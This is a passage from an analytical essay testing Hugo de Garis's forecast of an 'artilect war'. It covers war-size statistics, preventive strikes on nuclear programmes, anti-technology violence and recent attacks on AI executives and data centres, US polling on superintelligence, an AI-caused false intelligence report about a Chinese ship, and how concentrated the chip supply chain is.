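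Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, extended his model to a war with a billion battle deaths. Nautilus reported that year that the median wait for such a war was 1,339 years, with a 5 per cent chance of a wait under 400 years. Clauset told the magazine that nobody should use such figures as predictions. If the same rules had applied throughout human history, he said, a war of that size should already have happened, so the rules must have changed before the last two centuries.

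De Garis counts civilians as well as soldiers. In the Second World War, total deaths were more than four times battle deaths. If that ratio held, a war that killed a billion people in total would have about 230 million battle deaths. Under the power law, such a war would be about a quarter as common as wars the size of the Second World War, or roughly one in 650 years. A gigadeath war is therefore possible without any upward trend, but there is little statistical reason to expect one this century in particular.

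In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) examined how battle deaths changed from year to year between 1946 and 2008. They found that wars become very large mainly because the fighting intensifies, not simply because they start big or last long. In a given year, deaths were about as likely to rise tenfold, or even a hundredfold, as to fall by the same factor. Civil wars that were already very deadly tended to calm down, whereas wars between states carried a continuing risk of escalation.

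This is a reason to doubt that a preventive war between the United States and China would stay small. It is more reassuring about a war between Terrans and Cosmists, at least while they fight inside countries. Civil wars since 1946 have averaged about 21,000 battle deaths, against about 93,000 for wars between states. But the Chinese civil war caused more than a million from 1946 onwards, so the tendency of civil wars to calm down does not guarantee that one will stay small. The evidence on wars between states is also limited, because Clauset and colleagues had year-to-year changes for only 18 of them.

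### Whether war has declined

Pinker argued in 2011 that violence of nearly every kind has declined over the centuries. He did not claim that a huge war had become impossible, and he accepted Richardson's power law. *Organized violence as a never-ending story?* notes that he also admitted early death tolls are too uncertain to show which century was the worst. *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies* cites researchers who object to how his data group together deaths from widely different places and times.

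The case for a decline is strongest for the period since the Second World War. Lacina, Gleditsch and Russett (2006), in *The Declining Risk of Death in Battle*, found that a person's chance of dying in battle fell significantly after 1945 and again later. Clauset warns that dividing deaths by the world's population almost always makes violence appear to decline, because the population has grown so much. This method also assumes that a war in Yemen would become more violent if Canada's population doubled.

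Spagat and colleagues found evidence of a decline without relying on population. They argue that Clauset's list of 95 wars makes the 19th century look too peaceful because it leaves out fighting with peoples whom Britain and France did not recognise as states. The list includes no wars involving China before 1884, so it omits the Opium Wars. Using a newer list of 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011, they found that wars began much less often after 1950. The change remained clear when they counted only the larger wars.

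Other statisticians have found a change around 1950. Spagat and colleagues report that Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, identified that year, along with 1910 and possibly several other dates. An article from the University of Oslo reached partly different conclusions from Clauset's using the same data. Clauset's tests therefore don't settle whether a change occurred. Large wars are so rare that failing to detect a change is weak evidence against one, and he estimates that the present pattern would have to last about another century before his method could confirm a change.

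Spagat and colleagues think the Korean War helps explain the change. North Korea failed to conquer the South, and then the United States and its allies failed to conquer the North. Both sides learned that bold attempts to overturn the balance of power could be disastrous. Before the war, American generals had hardly considered deliberately limiting a war. Afterwards, leaders in Washington and Moscow competed worldwide but took more care to avoid fighting each other.

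If this explanation is right, the peace depends on leaders believing that war will not improve their position. A government might stop believing this if it expected a rival's superintelligence to disarm it. The years since 1950 therefore give grounds for optimism about ordinary rivalries, but they do not show how leaders would behave if they expected to lose their nuclear deterrent.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

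Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest precedent for an attack on a rival's AI programme. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when states attacked nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Most of these attacks took place during wars already under way. For example, British commandos and Allied bombers targeted a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway during the Second World War, and Iraq repeatedly bombed an unfinished Iranian power station in the 1980s.

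In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) found only two past peacetime strikes on nuclear facilities. Israel carried out both, against Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a reactor in Syria in 2007. Neither led to a wider war. Iraq was already occupied with its war against Iran when the Osirak raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Syria bulldozed the ruins of its reactor, apparently to hide what it had been building.

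Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, used statistics to study why states attack nuclear programs or seriously consider it. Their data covered every known case between 1941 and 2000. An attack was much more likely if the two countries had a history of violent conflict. The estimated effect was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, and other researchers later reproduced it from the original data. Attacks were also more likely against highly authoritarian governments and those whose foreign policy clashed with the attacker's.

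The United States and China meet all of these conditions. They fought each other in Korea, China has an authoritarian government, and the two countries disagree about much of world politics. Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not generally deter attackers. But the targets were mostly weak, and none of those attacked in peacetime could have destroyed its attacker, so the result may be weak evidence about an attack on a nuclear power.

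Fuhrmann also describes cases in which the expected consequences of an attack helped deter it. American officials decided against bombing China in the 1960s and North Korea in 1994 partly because they thought the consequences would be too severe. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, approved a raid on Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute. Indian officials worried about international condemnation, and Fuhrmann thinks the raid could well have led to war with Pakistan.

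### Why the United States did not strike first

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and some intellectuals urged it to use this advantage before the Soviet Union caught up. The mathematician John von Neumann, who used the word "singularity" before Vinge did, favoured a surprise attack. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy.

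President Truman's government did neither. In 1947 it had little more than a dozen bombs, too few to defeat a country the size of the Soviet Union, and the Soviet army might have occupied Western Europe in response to an attack. American intelligence did not know where the main Soviet nuclear sites were. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, several years earlier than analysts had expected. Many officials also thought an unprovoked attack would be wrong, and when the navy secretary publicly called for a preventive war in 1950, the government disowned his speech.

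This case is encouraging because the United States did not attack, even though it had a lead over a hostile rival and clear reason to fear that rival's progress. But it refrained partly because it could not have won easily. A country whose AI could find an enemy's missiles and disable the enemy's computers might expect an easier victory than Truman did.

President Kennedy worried deeply about a Chinese bomb. According to Fuhrmann, Kennedy's government considered using small nuclear weapons against China's nuclear facilities and sending saboteurs from Taiwan. His officials also sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action, without success. Some State Department planners argued that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power much. The United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

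Those planners were right that China's first bombs would not let it dominate the United States. The danger Kennedy imagined was much smaller than the one facing a government that expects a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage. His restraint is therefore weaker evidence about superintelligence than it seems.

### Iran in 2025

In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran's nuclear programme was less likely than news reports suggested. Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war, and Iran had spread its facilities over many sites, some perhaps secret. Even a successful raid would only have delayed the programme, because Iran had the engineers to rebuild.

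Israel attacked anyway on 13 June 2025, bombing facilities and killing military commanders and nuclear scientists. Nine days later, American aircraft struck three nuclear sites, including one deep inside a mountain. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and some at an American base in Qatar. The fighting lasted twelve days and killed about a thousand people in Iran and about thirty in Israel.

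The war fits their findings in one respect, because Israel and Iran already had a history of violent conflict, having exchanged direct missile and air strikes in 2024. But Iran's many sites did not protect it from attack, even though Fuhrmann and Kreps had good reasons to doubt that an attack would end its nuclear programme. Scattered data centres may not protect an AI programme either, if the attacker would accept only delaying it.

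The deaths of Iran's scientists also have precedents. Researchers writing for Georgia Tech found that at least four countries have captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists in nine national nuclear programmes. A state that feared a rival's AI could try the same methods, which are cheaper than bombing and easier to deny. But according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, attacks on a nuclear programme can drive it underground and give outsiders a false sense of security.

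### When the target can hit back

Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025 had no nuclear weapons when their nuclear sites were attacked. The United States and China both have them, so a strike on either country's AI programme would have no close precedent. The nearest case was in 1991, when Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor during the Gulf War. The missiles missed, and Israel did not respond with nuclear weapons.

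During a border crisis in 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, the Soviet Union seriously considered bombing Chinese nuclear facilities. Fuhrmann cites this as a reason to doubt that nuclear weapons rule out preventive attacks. However, the Soviet Union did not attack even though China's arsenal was tiny, and it would have had far more to fear from attacking the United States.

Preventive war can go beyond strikes on single facilities. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 was supposed to remove chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, but investigators found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. The invasion and the years of fighting that followed killed well over a hundred thousand people. A mistaken belief about a weapons programme can therefore cause a serious war, though this one fell far short of a major war by the standard of ten million deaths.

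The First World War is a more worrying precedent. German generals feared that Russia's growing army and railways would make it unbeatable within a few years, and some of them preferred to fight in 1914, while they still expected to win. Historians disagree about how much this fear mattered compared with alliances, mistakes and ambition. If it mattered a great deal, preventive motives have already helped cause a major war between powers that could hit back. The precedent is imperfect, though, because the generals feared Russia's army and railways rather than an invention that would let it rule the world.

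### Movements against technologies

De Garis expects opponents of artilects to begin with assassination and sabotage, and the English Luddites used both. Between 1811 and 1816, textile workers smashed machines they blamed for low wages and lost jobs. The government sent about 12,000 troops to the affected districts and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Luddites murdered a mill owner, William Horsfall, in 1812, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York the following January. The movement never formed an army, and it failed to stop the use of the machines.

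Opponents of nuclear power had more success and were mostly peaceful. They occupied building sites, marched and went to court. Austrian voters rejected a finished power station in a referendum in 1978, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. The worst violence was in the Basque Country, where the separatist group ETA killed five people who worked on the Lemóniz power station, including two senior engineers. The station never opened, so terrorism probably helped to stop a technology in one place. But ETA was already fighting for Basque independence and took up the campaign against the station as part of that struggle.

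The campaign against genetically modified crops was milder still. Activists in several countries pulled up experimental plants, and arsonists burned university offices in Michigan in 1999, but the campaign does not seem to have killed anyone. Voters and shoppers also supported it. European governments restricted the crops and supermarkets removed products from their shelves, so opponents had little reason to take up arms.

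Ted Kaczynski, the American mathematician known as the Unabomber, was the nearest thing to a real Terran. Between 1978 and 1995 he killed three people and injured 23 with home-made bombs, many sent by post. He wanted a revolution against industrial society as a whole and persuaded newspapers to print his 35,000-word manifesto. Many people read it and some admired it, but no revolution followed.

De Garis could answer that these movements had less at stake. Luddites feared poverty, and few opponents of genetically modified maize expected it to cause human extinction. The campaign against nuclear weapons is a fairer comparison, because many of its supporters believed the weapons might destroy civilisation within their lifetimes. About a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982, and hundreds of thousands marched in European capitals. They did not form an army or try to kill the people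 who built the bombs, and a few years later the American and Soviet governments began to reduce their arsenals.

### Wars over religion and ideology

People have fought enormous wars over beliefs, sometimes against their neighbours. In France, Catholics and Protestants who lived in the same towns massacred each other in eight civil wars between 1562 and 1598. The Thirty Years' War, which began with a religious revolt in Bohemia in 1618, may have reduced the population by a third or more in parts of Germany and Eastern Europe, according to *Environmental Health*. Living in the same towns would not by itself stop Terrans and Cosmists from fighting.

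In both cases, however, people with armies took sides. French nobles led the two camps and held fortified towns. The Thirty Years' War spread because Denmark, Sweden and France joined, and Catholic France fought on the Protestant side to weaken its rivals.

The Taiping movement is the best example for de Garis, because its founder began without an army, yet his new belief grew into a war that killed tens of millions of people. Hong Xiuquan was a village schoolteacher who failed the civil service examinations and came to believe that he was the younger brother of Jesus. His followers rose against the government in 1851, captured Nanjing two years later and ruled a large part of China until 1864.

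Hong succeeded partly because the Chinese government was weak. It had recently lost a war to Britain, and poverty and ethnic conflict gave him thousands of recruits who had little to lose. The Bolsheviks also took power from a failing government, after the First World War had broken the discipline of the Russian army. The civil war that followed killed perhaps ten million people. The governments that back the builders in de Garis's 2008 account are rich and heavily armed. A Terran Lenin would have a much better chance in a country that had just lost a war, but that earlier war might well have had nothing to do with artilects.

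## Opinion polls and observed conflict over AI

De Garis's own evidence that the public would divide into Terrans and Cosmists came from votes he held at the end of his talks. He asked the audience to vote yes or no on whether humanity should build "these godlike massively intelligent machines" despite the risk that they would decide to wipe out humanity. He reports that the result was usually between 40/60 and 60/40, and he thinks such an even split will make the artilect war more bitter.

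Hugo de Garis's audiences did not represent the public. They had chosen to attend a talk about artilects, and they voted just after hearing that the question might lead to billions of deaths. The wording of his question made artilects sound both magnificent and terrifying, and it offered no option for people who would build them only if they could first be made safe.

The votes do not show that de Garis's audiences contained two camps. He noticed that most people, including himself, were highly ambivalent. If everyone in an audience of 100 were so undecided that they voted as if by tossing a coin, the result would fall between 40/60 and 60/40 about 96 per cent of the time. Fifty convinced Cosmists and fifty convinced Terrans would also split evenly, but only that audience would contain people likely to fight.

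### Polls on superintelligence

Pollsters have since put related questions to representative samples of Americans, and the answers depend heavily on which choices they offer. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) describes a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Respondents chose between two policies at a time. These are three of the results from AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, an online account of the same poll:

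| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% | 21% |
| A temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |

The large majority in the last row is weak evidence of Terran support because the question, like de Garis's vote, offers only the two extremes. When voters could choose safety standards instead, two thirds preferred them to a ban. The 21 per cent who still chose the ban are the poll's closest match to the Terrans, though some of them may simply dislike AI. The 8 per cent who wanted no regulation are an even poorer match for the Cosmists, because a person can oppose regulation without wanting machines to replace humanity.

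De Garis could reply that the popular middle option may not exist. His Terrans believe nobody can guarantee control of an artilect, so safety standards would not satisfy them. If standards failed in a public and frightening way, the voters who now prefer them would have to choose again, and the last row suggests many would accept a ban. But the ban in that row is temporary, and the Terrans want artilects never to be built.

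An earlier American poll asked its question differently, which may explain why its results seem to contradict these. According to PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*, 63 per cent of voters agreed that regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence, 16 per cent disagreed and 21 per cent did not know. Those voters were responding to a single statement, and people tend to agree with statements put to them. They also could not say that they preferred strict standards. Support for stopping superintelligence is therefore broad, but much of it may depend on what the alternatives are.

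Many Americans think AI is dangerous. In October 2025 the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults and found that 48.6 per cent saw AI as very or extremely risky for society, while 34.7 per cent saw it as that risky for the average American. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that two thirds of adults see at least a 61 per cent chance of "significant harm to humanity" if companies develop advanced AI without proper safeguards. The institute campaigns on this subject, and its condition about safeguards makes it easier to agree, but both surveys found widespread concern.

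De Garis expects political parties to form around the question. The Wisconsin researchers found that AI was not a polarised issue in the United States, and that this had changed little since their 2022 survey. If Republicans and Democrats each contain people on both sides, neither party has much reason to become the Terran party, although that could change quickly if one of them thought it would win votes.

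All these polls surveyed Americans. De Garis's worldwide coup would need Terrans in China and Europe as well as in the United States, and American opinion is weak evidence of how many Terrans there are in other countries.

### Strong feelings and willingness to fight

Majority support for a ban does not mean that people would fight for one. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 American citizens in February and March 2026 and found that 49 per cent opposed new data centres in their area, including 31 per cent who strongly opposed them, while only 21 per cent were in favour. Someone who strongly opposes a data centre may sign a petition, vote against a councillor or do nothing.

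Ordinary polls are also a bad way to find people who would use violence. The United States has about 270 million adults. If one in ten thousand were prepared to attack an AI company, those 27,000 people would be more than enough for a long campaign of terrorism. Yet a poll of 1,000 adults would have about a 90 per cent chance of including none of them. A poll could just as easily overstate the number. If 1 per cent of respondents ticked the wrong box, the result would suggest that there were 2.7 million violent extremists.

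According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, the number of Americans who fear AI matters less than whether some of them come to see violence as acceptable. *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026), an article about the CSIS study in the Brazilian magazine Exame, lists the changes that would worry CSIS researchers most, including attackers copying each other's methods, open support for violence in extremist communities, and a spreading belief that protests and elections cannot stop the technology.

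CSIS compares this last danger to the struggle against apartheid. After South African police suppressed the Sharpeville protest in 1960 and the government banned the African National Congress, some ANC members concluded that peaceful politics had become impossible and founded an armed wing the next year. Opponents of AI in the United States still have courts, elections and council meetings, which CSIS thinks may reduce the incentive for violence.

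### The organised camps

The organised opponents of superintelligence mostly use those channels. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) links to a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. Another bill would require an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems. In September, PauseAI protesters demonstrated outside Downing Street in London and spun a "Wheel of the Probability of Doom". The movement's fears resemble those de Garis described, but its allies in Congress give it less reason to attempt a coup.

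Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as quickly as possible, are the obvious candidates for the other camp. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. His argument is about human welfare, whereas a true Cosmist would want artilects even if people died as a result. Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award, is one of a few people who come closer to that view. He has argued in lectures that people should prepare for AI to succeed them and need not fear it, but he does not propose fighting those who disagree.

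The people who run the leading AI companies fit neither camp. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026, and on 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace and that countries cooperate. According to the Indian news agency ANI, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the companies needed to pace the frontier, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less convinced that the whole industry had to slow down.

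Some of their employees go further. Biddle reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said AI's developers sincerely think it may wipe out humanity within this decade. His former colleague Evan Hubinger agreed and put the chance of extinction above 10 per cent. De Garis worried that laboratories would prefer to hire Cosmists and so employ few people willing to raise the alarm, but at Anthropic, at least, some of the developers share the Terrans' main fear and say so in public.

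Executives who call for a slower pace have continued to build, and sceptics may suspect that they want to attract favourable regulation or make their products sound powerful. Still, while de Garis predicted that attacks would make the Cosmists more determined, Altman wrote after the attack on his home that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified". A builder who publicly concedes this is easier to bargain with than one who thinks a single artilect is worth more than humanity.

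A slower pace would give opponents the five years or more that de Garis thought they would need to organise. But it would also give engineers longer to make AI safe and governments longer to agree on rules, which would leave people with less reason to fight.

### Attacks on AI executives and companies

By September 2025 there was little sign of the assassinations and sabotage that de Garis predicts. *The Coming Violent Backlash Against AI* (2025), by the risk consultancy RANE, reported only sporadic plots and a few low-level attacks on AI infrastructure such as data centres. RANE nevertheless thought AI was very likely to contribute to extremist violence in the coming years.

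An attack that closely resembles de Garis's prediction came seven months later, at about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, when a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set a gate on fire. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters soon afterwards. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that he struck the building's glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside.

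Moreno-Gama was allegedly carrying kerosene and a document titled "Your Last Warning", which listed names and addresses and called for killing AI executives and investors and for others to join him. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) cites court papers showing that he also wrote about "our impending extinction". Nobody was hurt. He has pleaded not guilty to the federal explosives charges and to state charges including two counts of attempted murder.

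If the allegations are true, the suspect attacked the head of an AI company because he feared superintelligence, and he hoped to start a movement. There is little sign that anyone followed him. PauseAI told reporters that he had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. According to Newsmax's *Attempted Murder Charge in Attack on OpenAI CEO Home* (2026), none explicitly called for violence, though PauseAI had flagged one as "ambiguous". The Future of Life Institute condemned the attack.

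Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reports that police looked for a possible accomplice, a young woman who had telephoned the suspect's hotel to ask for a late checkout. Even if she helped him, two people would be too few to count as a camp. New details about his mental health emerged at a hearing in July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). If illness largely explained the attack, it would be weaker evidence of the views of AI's opponents.

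Two days after the firebombing, someone in a passing car appeared to fire a shot at Altman's home. Police arrested two people and booked them for negligent discharge of a firearm. Thubron's *Man who vandalized Sam Altman's home claimed AI would end humanity* gives no motive for the shot, so there is no good reason to count it as an attack on AI.

*Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that protesters wrecked an AI laboratory in September 2026 and left graffiti urging people to "Burn the Data Centers". Because several people took part, the attack is closer to the sabotage in de Garis's account than a lone man's assassination attempt is, but it still falls far short of an organised first strike.

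By the time of its study, CSIS had found no organisation behind the attacks, no link between the attackers and no deaths. Assassination attempts have begun much earlier in the century than de Garis expected, but the later steps in his scenario will not necessarily follow. A lone attacker with kerosene cannot seize a government, and in this case the authorities arrested him within hours.

### Anger about data centres

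Many attacks on AI have little to do with superintelligence. Just before one in the morning on 6 April 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis, while he and his eight-year-old son slept. The attacker left a note that read "NO DATA CENTERS". Five days earlier, a city commission had approved rezoning for a $500 million data centre in Gibson's district. Gibson publicly supported the project, but residents objected to the water and electricity it would use and the pollution it might cause. Police had reported no arrest by late October.

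CSIS classes both this shooting and the attack on Altman's home as terrorism, but the two suggest different remedies. A developer could meet some of the Indianapolis residents' objections by paying for its own electricity, using less water or building somewhere else. None of these steps would reassure a person who expects AI to kill everyone. A Terran would gain little from driving a data centre out of Indianapolis if the company then built it in Texas.

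The Soufan Center (2026), which studies security threats, found that some of the most threatening rhetoric against AI arose in local disputes over building data centres. It describes resistance from Malaysia to Spain, with most of the anger directed at elected officials. Gliha and Freeman (2026) report in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* that by September, American officials were facing threats and police were arresting residents at public meetings.

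*Beyond Misuse* suggests why a councillor might become the target. When an automated system costs someone a job or a benefit, responsibility is spread among programmers, managers and officials, and none of them clearly made the decision. *Beyond Misuse* calls this an accountability gap and argues that anger may then turn towards whoever is visible, such as an executive, a local politician or the owner of a building. The theory draws on earlier violence and a few recent cases, and does not predict how often attacks will happen.

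The same article warns that officials who treat all opposition to AI as extremism could make violence more likely. It argues that people increasingly see real harm from AI while legitimate ways to object seem closed to them. CSIS is more hopeful about people having ways to object, because political parties and civic groups have taken up worries about jobs, privacy and corporate power. The disagreement matters to de Garis's forecast because frustrated local campaigners who already distrust AI companies could join the Terrans.

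Other groups have their own causes. CSIS reports that by early September 2026, vandals had destroyed more than 240 number-plate cameras made by Flock Safety, an American surveillance company. White supremacists in Michigan and Texas have combined slogans against data centres with antisemitic ones. According to SOFX's *FBI, DHS Track Anti-Tech Extremism as AI Backlash Grows*, a regional intelligence centre in Virginia warned that anti-government extremists had prepared to attack data centres and other infrastructure. Such people might attack the same buildings as a Terran, but they would be unlikely to agree on what to do afterwards.

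Guarding data centres might only shift attacks elsewhere. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* points out that the centres depend on substations, power lines and water supplies, which are harder to protect. It advises investigators to look for a specific target, scouting, the means to attack and steps towards action, because hostile comments alone are weak evidence of a plot.

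### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN, describes an alarming incident between the United States and China that was unrelated to a race to superintelligence. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false report prepared using AI circulated through the American military. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed Americans prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air.

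Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the chatbot drew its wrong conclusion from a combination of public information and secret intercepted signals. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, so the error reached commanders in a form they were used to trusting.

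CNN based its account of the preparations on four unnamed sources. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". Biddle writes that the incident could have led to human extinction.

That could have happened, but only if the Americans had boarded the ship, China had responded with force, and both governments had kept escalating until they used nuclear weapons. An older case suggests that they might have stopped well before that. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After a tense standoff at sea, inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but there was no war. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because an armed boarding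 during a war with Iran would have been more dangerous than an agreed inspection.

The *Yinhe* affair also shows that intelligence services can make this kind of mistake without AI. But a chatbot can make it faster, and far more people can now use one. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy to give about three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models. Experts quoted in the Hindustan Times article *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* say that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, and that there is no single standard for checking the tools' output.

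If the ship had led to a major war, the war would have come before the singularity, but fear of the singularity would not have caused it. The AI race would have contributed only indirectly. According to Ynetnews, the American military is adopting AI quickly partly because it worries about falling behind China, and the rush gives analysts less time to learn when a chatbot is wrong.

### Talks between the United States and China

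A week after CNN's story, the two governments agreed to talk more about AI. The United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 25 September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. The next exchange was due by November, according to Axios, which also reported the announcement. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune. The leaders had already told their representatives in May to set up a channel for talks, so the September agreement was probably not a response to the incident with the ship.

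A channel for discussing AI incidents could help if one country's AI system broke into the other's computers without being ordered to. It would have been less useful in the case of the ship, because the American officials who believed the false report did not know they had an AI incident to discuss. They prevented a confrontation by checking their own evidence.

The talks also do not solve the commitment problem. Neither country has agreed to stop building more powerful AI or to let the other inspect its data centres, and a promise made now might not be kept once one of them had a decisive advantage. Fear of being behind could become a problem for the United States too. In a June 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 36 per cent of American adults thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12 per cent thought the United States was, and a third were not sure. Those beliefs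 could increase support for talks, for a faster race or for action against China's programme.

The American name for the dialogue suggests that U.S. officials now take superintelligence seriously enough to raise it with a rival, though Clark warned that this kind of belief could also make war more likely.

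## What a major war would do to AI development

A major war before the singularity could prevent it permanently, delay it or bring it closer. Delaying it would take much less destruction than preventing it permanently, because frontier AI depends on a small number of factories, many of them in Taiwan and well within range of Chinese missiles. The war could bring the singularity closer if those factories survived and frightened governments spent heavily on AI, as they did on radar and nuclear physics in the Second World War.

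### The suppliers behind frontier AI

Making a chip can take more than a thousand steps and as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to figures cited in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Running out of just one chemical can stop production. AI chips with the smallest features require lithography machines that print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, according to the OECD. Another factory then binds the processor to stacks of fast memory, a step called advanced packaging.

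Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how few suppliers control each stage. These are some of the results:

| Input | Main suppliers | Share of the world market |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, a Dutch company | 100% |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, a Taiwanese company | About 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | 100% between them |
| Gallium, a metal used in some chips | Producers in China | 99% |
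| Cloud computing | The three largest companies | 63% |

Akimitsu's index of concentration adds up the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would be just as concentrated. That number is about seven for cloud computing but only 2.4 for high-bandwidth memory. An enemy could therefore do more lasting damage to AI by hitting a few memory factories than by hitting one cloud company.

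The danger with gallium is losing the supply entirely, since it accounts for so little of a chip's cost that even a large price rise would hardly matter. Even without a war, China banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024, and Lawfare suggests that China could look for ways to slow American AI if it decided that the United States was close to a breakthrough.

Data centres also need electricity. Akimitsu notes that a new American power plant typically waits about five years to connect to the grid, and that new transmission lines can take four to eight years to build. A country that lost both its data centres and its power lines would have to replace both, though a wartime government could probably skip much of the waiting.

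### Taiwan's share of advanced chips

Factories in Taiwan make about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, which do the calculations in AI systems, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. In December 2025 Semafor put the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's share of the most advanced chips at over 90 per cent, and the German broadcaster DW gives the same figure for AI chips. TSMC's share differs slightly from Taiwan's because the company also has a factory in Arizona. Taiwan's share is considerably lower under a broader definition of "advanced". The research firm TrendForce put it at 71 per cent in 2021 and expects 58 per cent by 2030, according to I-Connect007's *U.S. to Hold Over 20% of Advanced Semiconductor Capacity by 2030*.

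TSMC's first Arizona factory has been producing in high volume since late 2024, and TrendForce reports that the second should do so in the second half of 2027. In July 2026 the company announced another $100 billion for Arizona, including four more factories, bringing its planned investment there to $265 billion (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC announces additional US$100 billion investment in Arizona*, 2026). Before that expansion, its chairman, C. C. Wei, said that Arizona would eventually have about 30 per cent of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*).

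The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wants 40 per cent of leading-edge chip manufacturing in the United States before the current administration leaves office. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called moving 40 per cent of the island's capacity "impossible", according to Evertiq's *Taiwan pushes back on US calls to relocate semiconductor capacity* (2026). Taiwan's economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said he could not make Lutnick's numbers add up. UDN's *台積電熊本二廠導入3奈米* reports that his ministry had earlier expected Taiwan to have four times as much advanced capacity as the United States even in 2036. Kung added that a planned factory in Japan would raise the overseas share by only one or two percentage points.

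Construction dates support Taiwanese officials who play down the move of chip production to Arizona, although these officials have a reason to do so, because many Taiwanese believe that the world's need for their chips protects them. If a war began before 2028, TSMC would have only about two advanced factories running in Arizona. In January 2026, the company was still seeking a permit for its first advanced packaging plant there.

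### What a blockade or invasion would stop

China could cut off the supply of Taiwan's chips by blockading the island, without invading it. Chinese military writers discuss blockades extensively, according to a study carried by The Republic of Agora (2025). Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and normally stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, which generates more than 40 per cent of its electricity. A tight blockade would soon force the government to choose between powering homes and powering chip factories. It would also hold up chemicals and spare parts for the factories, and finished chips could not leave if airlines stopped flying.

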